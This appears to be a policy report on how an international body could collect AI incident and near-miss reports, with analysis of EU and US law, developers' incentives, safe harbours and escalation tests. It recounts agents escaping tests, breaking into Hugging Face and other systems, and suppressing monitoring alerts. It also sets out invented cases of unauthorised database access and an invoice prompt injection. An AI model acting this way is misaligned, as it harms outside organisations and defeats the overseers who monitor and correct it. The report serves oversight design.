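The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so California's first three categories did not apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena tested it against the fourth, which has three conditions. The first was deception. They thought the agents might have met it by getting around OpenAI's restrictions to obtain stolen answers, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to meet, because copying test answers is far less serious than causing a catastrophe.

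Later evidence also makes the first condition look weaker. OpenAI staff gave a fuller account at a security conference in August, and *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, concludes from it that concealment was not the main problem. California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, and it probably does not meet the threshold in New York's or Illinois's laws either, because they use the same definition.

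Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the only remaining rule that might have applied. Article 73 almost certainly did not, since an agent taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system as the Act defines the term. The White House's instruction came three months too late, and the Chinese measures cover networks operated in China.

### Whether EU law covers a developer's tests

OpenAI notified the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

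Küsters, of the think tank CEP, argues that the EU AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to companies whose models are already on the market. The model with the largest role in the breach was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

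The Commission takes a middle position. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape during development means the company has put it into service.

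There is also a broader argument that the Act covers internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, builds it in steps:

1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use in the Union".
2. If a company builds its own general-purpose model into such a system, the Act's preamble says that the model should count as placed on the market.
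3. The exemption for scientific research covers only systems that a company develops and uses for that "sole purpose".

Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law to work out what counts as scientific research. That law distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. By analogy, a small model built to study how deception arises would be exempt, but a model that helps engineers build the company's next product would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because some purely scientific projects are enormous. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026).

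Pistillo's argument works better for a model that a developer's staff use every day than for the July test, because OpenAI was still testing its model and the exemption for testing is separate from the one for scientific research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the testing exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions". But that term refers to planned trials with human participants and prior approval, so an unplanned break-in fits it badly.

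The text more naturally reads as exempting an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the breach, was already on sale in the EU, the case for a report is stronger, because the code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". That argument would not apply to a breach involving only unreleased models.

Even without the exemption, a lawyer could dispute whether the harm was serious enough to report. The code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them, and under the code, the Act's definition prevails in a conflict. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if copying private code counted as serious harm to property or another listed harm. If the five-day deadline applied, it ran out on 25 July, five days after OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

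OpenAI's later conduct shows how little guidance the threshold gives. The company filed an EU report about the German wiki, although nobody had shown measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* could not establish which obligation the report fell under. OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. An international body should avoid this uncertainty by stating that its rules cover tests and internal use.

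### Harm or potential harm

If developers must report only events that cause serious harm, they will file few reports, mostly about events that governments would hear of anyway. Arnold and Llerena make this point about the state laws, noting that nobody needs a reporting system to learn that 50 people have died. GovAI's September brief lists near misses first among its seven recommendations.

Potential harm is a difficult threshold for reporting because it has no natural lower limit. Anthropic's search of about 481 million records shows how much the number of reports depends on the rule's wording. If developers had to report only break-ins at outside organisations, Anthropic would have had four cases. If they had to report every broken instruction, and a model broke an instruction in one of every 1,000 records, Anthropic alone would file 481,000 reports, about as many as NASA's aviation analysts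 now handle in four years.

A body can avoid both extremes by basing reporting rules on how close an event came to causing harm. An agent that breaks into a database and is stopped by the last safeguard has come much closer than one that considers breaking in and decides against it. Developers could report break-ins like this individually and give only totals for cases where the agent decided not to act.

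### Released models or internal use too

Nearly all the known agent incidents of 2026 happened during training, testing or internal use, so a rule limited to released models would have missed them. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover such events. Arnold and Llerena agree, because developers are usually the first to use their most capable models and may do so with fewer safeguards than customers get.

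State law has moved slightly in this direction. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, as Pistillo notes, and Illinois's law includes "development" as a trigger, according to Huxiu. But the main disclosure duties in both states still depend on deployment.

The case against covering internal use is that training is supposed to bring out bad behaviour so that engineers can correct it. A developer that tests its models harshly will see more failures than one that barely tests them, so if it had to report each failure, it would have more paperwork and look more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena describe how a company can also avoid reporting by assessing its risks less, if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

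One proposal is for periodic reports on unreleased models, which companies could combine and anonymise. This would suit failures that stay inside a test. A failure that spreads beyond the test deserves its own report, because it affects people who never agreed to take part and because another developer's model may have the same fault.

### A list, a judgement or a surprise

The simplest threshold is a fixed list of reportable events. If such a list had included unapproved message boards, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to decide in June whether the agents' board mattered. But few people would have thought to include them before 2026, and any fixed list will lag behind the technology.

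The EU relies more on judgement, since people must interpret the word "serious". This lets officials deal with events that nobody foresaw, but it also lets a company decide that an embarrassing event was not serious. Honest people will also disagree, as national health offices did when they applied WHO's much clearer rule.

Arnold and Llerena propose a threshold based on what people could learn from a report. Developers would report information that is unexpected, points to advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or shows a failure of safety or security. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but events involving neither could also qualify. A regulator could stop requiring reports of a type of event once people understood it well.

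A rule that developers must report unexpected behaviour would have covered the agent that got online in May, but each company would decide what it finds unexpected. A nervous developer might report everything, while one that has watched its agents cheat for a year may no longer be surprised when they do, and might stop reporting just as the behaviour becomes common.

Alejandro Ortega's 2025 proposal for a national-security incident regime suggests a less subjective way to decide whether an event was unexpected. Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case" explaining why the system is safe enough to deploy. It would later notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help revise the developer's safety procedures. An international body could build on this by treating any event that contradicts a written claim as unexpected. If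 OpenAI had written "the test machines cannot reach the internet", the event in May would have counted as unexpected because it proved the claim false, whether or not it surprised the staff.

Ortega's regime starts only after deployment, so the body would have to ask for similar claims about internal tests. Developers would also be tempted to write claims too vague to be wrong. The body could address this by requiring a few specific claims, such as which systems a model can reach and who can shut it down.

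The best threshold probably combines these approaches, as the health regulations do with their short list of diseases and four questions. Developers would always report certain events, such as a break-in at another organisation or the theft of a model's weights. They would also report anything that contradicted a written safety claim and send quarterly totals of lesser failures.

### How soon to report

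A good threshold is of little use if developers have too long to report. For each of the three events that OpenAI's staff noticed, the table shows how many days would have been left before the first break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July if OpenAI had reported the event on the last permitted day.

| Event noticed | 1-day deadline | 5-day deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 45 days left | 41 days left | 31 days left |
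| 27 June | 13 days left | 9 days left | 1 day too late |
| 5 July | 5 days left | 1 day left | 9 days too late |

California's usual 15-day deadline would have been too long for two of the three events, even without counting the time an analyst needs to read the report. Arnold and Llerena would accept relaxed deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can concentrate on fixing the problem. As a compromise, they also suggest that the company send a simple notice first and the details later. For near misses that could recur at another company, the first notice should arrive within a day or so. It need only cover what happened, what kind of test or task was involved and whether it is still going on.

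According to Arnold and Llerena, existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the causes and any safeguards that failed. Under the code, a company can leave gaps in its first report, update it every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Two definitions to try

The following definitions cover training, testing, internal use and released models. They are a starting point for drafting, not wording from any existing law.

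> **Near miss from misalignment:** An AI system, without authorisation, accesses a computer system or data outside the list approved for its task, or disables or evades a control or monitor. It causes no harm but could have used that access or freedom to cause serious harm.

> A **near miss from misuse** occurs when a person tries to use an AI system to cause serious harm and either gets past at least one of the developer's safeguards or shows that they could carry out the plan, but the harm does not happen.

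A developer can apply the first definition before an investigation because it does not depend on the model's intent. The second excludes most refused requests, which would otherwise make up nearly all the reports. If an event causes harm, the developer reports it as an incident instead.

Here is how they apply to three invented events.

| Event | Misalignment near miss? | Misuse near miss? |
|---|---|---|
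| An unreleased model has the task of speeding up a program. It uses a password it was not given to open the payroll database. A monitor cuts it off after four minutes, before it changes anything. | Yes | No |
| A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice. A developer's purchasing agent follows them and uploads 40,000 customer records to an unapproved website. The site has already closed the fraudster's account, so nobody collects the records. | Yes | Yes |
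| A user asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas, says it is for a novel and gets a refusal. The user does not try again. | No | No |

The payroll case involves no harm, and the model has never been on the market, so the case would probably fall outside both the EU's rules and California's. An analyst would still want to know about it, because the model might have changed or leaked the data if the monitor had been slower.

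The invoice case meets both definitions, but the developer may not know that on the first day. It would see only that its agent had uploaded customer records, which looks like misalignment, and might not find the hidden instructions until a week later. The reporting form should therefore let a developer tick both boxes or neither, and change its answer later. Otherwise staff may delay the report while they argue about the cause.

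The developer would report the refused question only in its quarterly totals. If the same user returned with three new accounts and a list of suppliers, the case would become a misuse near miss, because the user would have shown some ability to carry out the plan.

Under the first definition, a developer could avoid reporting events by approving more access than a task needs. If the developer had approved the model for every database in the company, opening the payroll records would not have counted. The body should require developers to list what the model may access before the task begins, and should check a sample of the lists for access the tasks don't need.

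The body should also test the wording before making it compulsory. A few developers could apply both definitions to a month of their own records and count the matches. If they found tens of thousands, the body could narrow the first definition to events in which only one safeguard was left. If they found none, the body should check whether their monitors would have noticed the payroll case.

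## Getting developers to report

A developer that notices a near miss in its own tests often knows something that nobody outside the company could discover. Reporting it hurts the company right away, while keeping quiet hurts it only if someone finds out. In 2026 some developers were slow to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

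### What a developer loses by reporting

A developer's report can become evidence in a lawsuit and attract a regulator's attention. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. A developer that reports may also lose customers and reveal trade secrets.

A developer that reports honestly also ends up with a worse record than rivals that report less. If two companies each have ten near misses a year, and one reports eight while the other reports one, the first will look eight times as dangerous.

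Few developers had promised to report serious incidents before 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed companies' policies in late 2025 and found no information about frameworks for reporting such incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI.

### When silence is cheaper

A developer that considers only its own costs will report an event if:

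cost of reporting < chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose reporting an event would cost a developer $20 million in legal fees, lost sales and staff time. If the developer says nothing, there is a 30% chance that outsiders will find out, and this exposure would cost it $50 million. These figures are invented, but they show which changes matter.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
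|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 million | 30% × $50 million = $15 million | Silence |
| Reporting costs half as much | $10 million | 30% × $50 million = $15 million | Reporting |
| Exposure is more likely | $20 million | 50% × $50 million = $25 million | Reporting |
| Near miss that outsiders rarely notice | $20 million | 5% × $50 million = $2.5 million | Silence |

In the last case, reporting would be cheaper than staying silent only if exposure cost the developer more than $400 million. Few courts would impose a penalty close to that for an event that harmed nobody, so penalties alone will not get developers to report near misses.

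Companies do not always follow this rule. Anthropic published its first three break-ins in July even though the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. The chance of exposure was probably low, so under the rule Anthropic would have kept quiet. Perhaps it valued a reputation for openness, or expected less criticism because OpenAI had just announced something worse. Still, a reporting system has to get reports from developers that would prefer to keep quiet.

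### Fines

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). At a 30% chance of exposure, a $1 million fine adds $300,000 to the expected cost of staying silent, which is still $4.7 million cheaper than reporting. The fine would have to exceed about $16.7 million to make reporting cheaper, or $350 million for the near miss. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

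The real incentive is even weaker, because a state can fine a developer only for hiding an event the law required it to report. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. The New York and Illinois laws, which share that definition, do not take effect until the start of 2027.

Much larger fines for withholding reports would give developers more reason not to look for reportable events, since they cannot report what they do not know about. Nervous lawyers might also report every trivial event to be safe.

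Fines work better against false reports than missing ones. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and suggests that regulator-approved auditors could help detect it. An auditor can check a report against the developer's logs, but a missing report is much harder to find because the auditor doesn't know where to look.

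### Whether disclosure invites lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than four months after the company announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Bonta argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that its practices are a public nuisance.

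Some of the case plainly came from OpenAI's own disclosures, and other developers will want to know how much. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's statement in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI also told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

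But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company had made only 27 of those incidents public. In its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

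Disclosure alone probably does not explain the lawsuit. Hugging Face had made the breach public before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the event itself secret. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its models, and California did not name it as a defendant. However, Anthropic's cases were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, so comparing the two companies is not conclusive.

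A cautious lawyer could still conclude that developers should tell investigators less. The complaint contains the figure of 80 incidents because OpenAI gave it to investigators. Developers will have more reason to disclose everything if the court eventually treats the gap between 80 and 27 as the main offence, but more reason to say nothing if it relies mainly on what OpenAI volunteered.

The financial risk is hard to estimate. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, but it could count violations differently, such as by the number of customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works, which could cost far more than the fines.

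### Safe harbours

A safe harbour would reduce this risk by limiting how others can use a report against the developer that filed it. In the paper that IAPS summarises, Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. The best evidence that such protection works comes from aviation. Pilots can keep their licences by reporting promptly, and reports in Denmark rose sharply after a change in the law.

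The main objection is that a safe harbour may shield negligence. A developer might leave a test network open to the internet for months, report the break-in that followed and escape responsibility. Lawmakers may also find it hard to defend immunity for some of the world's most valuable companies, as a reader argued in response to Accascina's CircleID article.

Much of this objection disappears if the law protects the report but not the incident it describes. Suppose a developer reports that its agent copied patient records from a hospital. A broad safe harbour would prevent the hospital from suing. A narrow one would only prevent anyone from using the report as evidence, so the hospital could still sue using its own records and any logs that a court ordered the developer to produce. The narrow version is fairer to the hospital but less attractive to the developer, because a lawyer could still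 use the report to work out what evidence to look for.

Conditions on legal protection can also exclude careless companies. A law could protect only reports filed within a few days, and withdraw the protection if the developer had seen the same hazard before and not fixed it. Under that rule, OpenAI could have earned protection by promptly reporting the agent that got online in May. Its claim for the July breach would have been weaker, because by then its staff had seen several related events.

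An international body cannot grant these protections itself. They have to bind everyone who might sue, including regional prosecutors and private citizens, and that requires national legislation. In the United States, it would probably take an act of Congress that overrides state law. At least eight states besides California are already suing OpenAI over its chatbot, and they would have reason to resist such an act.

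### Confidentiality

A body can offer some confidentiality more quickly through its own rules, by restricting access to reports and removing company names before sharing what it learns. But a promise that a court or a freedom-of-information request can override will not reassure many lawyers. Reports to Denmark's aviation authority fell by half after it had to make them public.

Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. An unnamed airline pilot could be any of tens of thousands of people, but there are only a few frontier developers. An alert that agents had attacked a platform for sharing models would have identified OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. The body could instead describe only the hazard, for example by warning that agents given unsolvable tasks tend to look for answers online. Other developers need that warning, and the report behind it could have come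 from any of them.

The objection to confidentiality is that the public may never learn what happened. In CircleID, Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default. The body would have to document any exception, allow others to review it and set a time limit. The company concerned could correct mistakes and point out dangers in publishing, but it could not decide alone what to withhold. Whatever the body publishes, a developer should still have to tell the organisations and people its agents harmed.

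California will soon try a version of this. By January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. Yearly summaries come too late to serve as alerts, and the first could be nearly empty if few incidents meet the law's high threshold.

### Useful information in return

Developers might report more willingly if they also received warnings from other developers. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in a pilot of this exchange, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*.

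The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as prompts that get past their safeguards
- threats to models, such as attempts to steal or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking

Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. These limits are meant to protect trade secrets and avoid breaking competition law.

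Outsiders know little about how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year's results promising and says shared information led to concrete improvements, but it does not say how many items members shared, how quickly or about what. The Future of Life Institute also found the details of the agreement's use unclear.

The agent incidents suggest that the sharing arrangement had gaps. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to it for 14 months, yet Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. OpenAI's staff may not have thought the early events were worth sharing. The arrangement's categories may also have been a poor fit, because an internet connection that someone left open is a fault in the test rather than the model.

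The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses are generally better suited to voluntary channels than to mandatory reports. It warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report, and that sharing quickly loses value when they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. The Forum's members would have to comply with mandatory reporting, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the warning about triggering a legal duty is sensible. A body could address it by stating that telling a competitor about a hazard does not count as admitting that the event was reportable.

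Another weakness of voluntary exchange is that a company can receive warnings without sending any. A body could reserve detailed analysis for developers that contribute, but it should send urgent warnings to everyone, since withholding one would endanger the public as well as the company. Kolt and colleagues suggest instead that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

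### The SAFE proposal

The most detailed industry plan appeared on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and turn them into guidance. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations.

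Members would report when an AI system gets into another organisation's systems without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, intent would make no difference. A developer would have to report a break-in even if the model believed it was in a simulation, as Anthropic's models seemed to.

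| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of data | 72 hours |
| Send a confidential first report to SAFE | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on what has been fixed | 90 days |

Reporting within four business days would have been soon enough for the event that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, but a report on the 5 July event would have given only two days' warning. Whether either event would have counted depends on how the final version defines a near miss.

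Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the login details it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the programme is modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, with the software that runs an agent serving as the flight recorder.

SAFE has two practical weaknesses. The first is that it offers no formal safe harbour, so a member that gives a frank account within four days could later face a lawsuit that draws on it. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security companies have long exchanged information about attacks, but explaining how your own model hacked someone else is harder than explaining how you were hacked. The second weakness is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the draft appeared, as Cybersecurity Dive noted,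 although most of the known agent incidents involved their models.

Accascina's criticism is about who would run SAFE. The exchange has no equivalent of NASA, a public institution that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft gives no role to an international public institution. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would be neutral and that no single company or part of the industry would control its findings. That would stop one company from dominating, but an exchange run by companies could still be slow to publish lessons that embarrassed several of them.

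Accascina does not want governments to take over SAFE or read its confidential reports. He suggests that bodies such as the OECD and the UN Panel help define the categories and distribute anonymised lessons, and that they ask for this role now, before a pilot sets the rules. He compares SAFE with the management of internet addresses, where private companies began coordinating in 1998 and took nearly 20 years to gain broad international acceptance.

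### Making silence riskier

Safe harbours and confidentiality reduce what a developer stands to lose by reporting. Outside detection raises the chance that an unreported incident will be exposed, and the two approaches work best together. The table uses the near miss from the earlier example to show how much a developer would have to lose from exposure before it chose to report.

| Cost of reporting | Chance of exposure | Exposure must cost more than |
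|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 5% | $400 million |
| $20 million | 20% | $100 million |
| $2 million | 5% | $40 million |
| $2 million | 20% | $10 million |

Organisations attacked by an agent can reveal an incident, especially if a shared office matches their reports with those of developers. But they will not see near misses that stay inside a developer's network.

Cloud providers, which rent computing power to developers, might notice a test machine connecting to an unexpected address. Alibaba's own firewall caught its ROME agent this way. But a provider usually cannot see why an agent made a connection, and it has promised its customers privacy. A developer that runs its own data centres has no outside provider to notice such connections.

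Auditors who inspect a developer's logs can find events that no outsider would see. If they examined a random fifth of its test runs, they would have a 20% chance of examining any given near miss, though they might not recognise it. The developer would not know which runs they would choose, so it could not safely hide any of them. But logs contain trade secrets and sometimes customers' data, so auditors would probably have to work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise, its experience will show whether such access is practical.

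### Protecting staff who speak up

Employees are often the first to see a hazard. In a letter of 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If this account is accurate, a protected channel to an outside body could have produced a warning as early as any near-miss report.

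American law gives such employees little protection. Most whistleblower laws cover people who report crimes or other violations, and poor monitoring of an AI test may not break any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2024 risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

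SB 53 bans retaliation and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but it protects safety warnings only if the danger reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe. An employee worried about weak monitoring might struggle to show that it does. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would instead protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, whether or not it is illegal. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Including contractors would matter for AI tests, since a contractor built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke out.

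In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked their phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research.

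The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he did it. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had permission for recruiting purposes, had asked for the access to end, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

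Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A developer has good reason to discipline people who mishandle information that could help someone steal a model. But whichever account is right, engineers who do not know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

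New whistleblower laws might not have helped the three, who describe their contacts as ordinary work rather than disclosures to a government. An incident body could reduce the uncertainty by having each developer name the people who may speak to it and list the subjects they may discuss without asking first. Other employees would need a separate, confidential way to report.

Such a route will bring in some mistaken or malicious reports. An employee may have seen only part of an event, or may resent a manager. The body could ask the developer to verify the facts without revealing who supplied them, as WHO asks a government to verify a newspaper article about an outbreak.

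### Events the developer has not noticed

These measures cannot produce a report if the developer does not know that anything happened. OpenAI found that its agents could suppress alerts, so even a developer that tries hard to detect incidents may miss them. After the breach, the company built new monitors and tested them by replaying the event. According to Constantin, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but engineers can easily build a monitor that catches an incident they already know about, and the next one may look different.

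An incident body should therefore find out what share of incidents and near misses each developer's monitoring detects, as well as what it has found. It could arrange drills in which a trusted team stages harmless near misses without telling the people who watch the monitors. If they noticed 12 out of 20, and the developer had reported 30 real events, the body could estimate that about 50 had occurred. This estimate would be too low if real near misses were harder to spot than staged ones, or if models recognised the drills and behaved differently. The drills would be more realistic if they were based on near misses that other developers had recently reported.

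## Receiving, investigating and publishing reports across borders

When a report arrives, staff have to decide how serious it is, whether it is accurate, who needs a warning and how much to tell the public. The right answers depend on the reporting system's purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies seven choices in designing such a system. It draws on nine US industries and recommends no single design, so the last column of the table is this report's suggestion for an international AI body.

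| Choice | Options | For an international AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outside researchers, companies, employees, governments | Developers, their staff and affected organisations report to an office that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security, since an agent's break-in is both |
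| How far the danger has gone | A hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | Near misses and harm, plus hazards that other developers may share |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory under national law for a short list of events, voluntary for the rest |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and disclosure, with audits and penalties left to national regulators |

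Whether a reporting system aims for learning or accountability affects most of the other choices. Few systems achieve both, because companies hesitate to volunteer information to an office that can fine them. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make their own oversight look weak. An international body will probably have no power to fine anyone, which should make developers more willing to share information with it.

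Neutrality alone will not attract reports, though. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, modelled on its aviation one, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. An AI body would need to show developers early that their reports lead to useful warnings.

### Sorting reports as they arrive

A developer could report to its national authority, which would pass on any reports that matter to other countries, or directly to the international body. A national office can filter out minor cases and may have the power to demand more detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national system before they join its incident reporting system. Direct reporting is faster, and it stops a government from withholding a report that would embarrass one of its leading companies.

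A single form that goes to both offices at once would avoid most of the delay. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does something similar. It is a single point of contact for reports of events such as environmental damage and railway accidents, and it forwards them to the right agencies. American cybersecurity reporting has no such contact point, and 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. If international staff often learn of events from journalists before a national office forwards the reports, the national filter is too slow.

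The body also has to match its threshold to its staff. Suppose it receives 200 reports a month and an analyst needs half a day for each. That is 100 days of work a month, enough for five full-time analysts. A growing backlog would mean the threshold is too low or the team is too small.

### Deciding which reports concern other countries

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a way to decide which events need an international response. Analysts put each event through eight tests and then *escalate* it (countries need to coordinate), issue an *alert* (countries need information or help) or *discard* it. The tests ask whether:

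1. AI helped to cause the event.
2. The event falls within the body's scope, since existing law may exclude areas such as military AI.
3. A model helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leaked, or the developer lost control of a model.
4. The event shares a root cause with other recent events, in which case analysts assess them together.
5. The event caused a recognised kind of harm, and the harm was "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels of a five-level scale.
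6. Containing the event requires several countries to work together.
7. Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. A near miss revealed a weakness that other systems or countries may share.

An event that meets the third test is escalated directly, even if nobody has been harmed. Other events generally need both severe harm and spread across borders to be escalated. A near miss that reveals a shared weakness leads to an alert. Gomez and colleagues left out intent because analysts can rarely determine it at this stage. Leaving it out would have helped with the Hugging Face breach, which first looked like misuse.

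The breach shows how the outcome can change as facts come in. The table assumes that OpenAI reported what it knew without delay.

| Date | What the body would have known | Deciding test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI agent had reached the internet without permission | 8 | Alert |
| 16 July | Unidentified AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | 6 | Alert |
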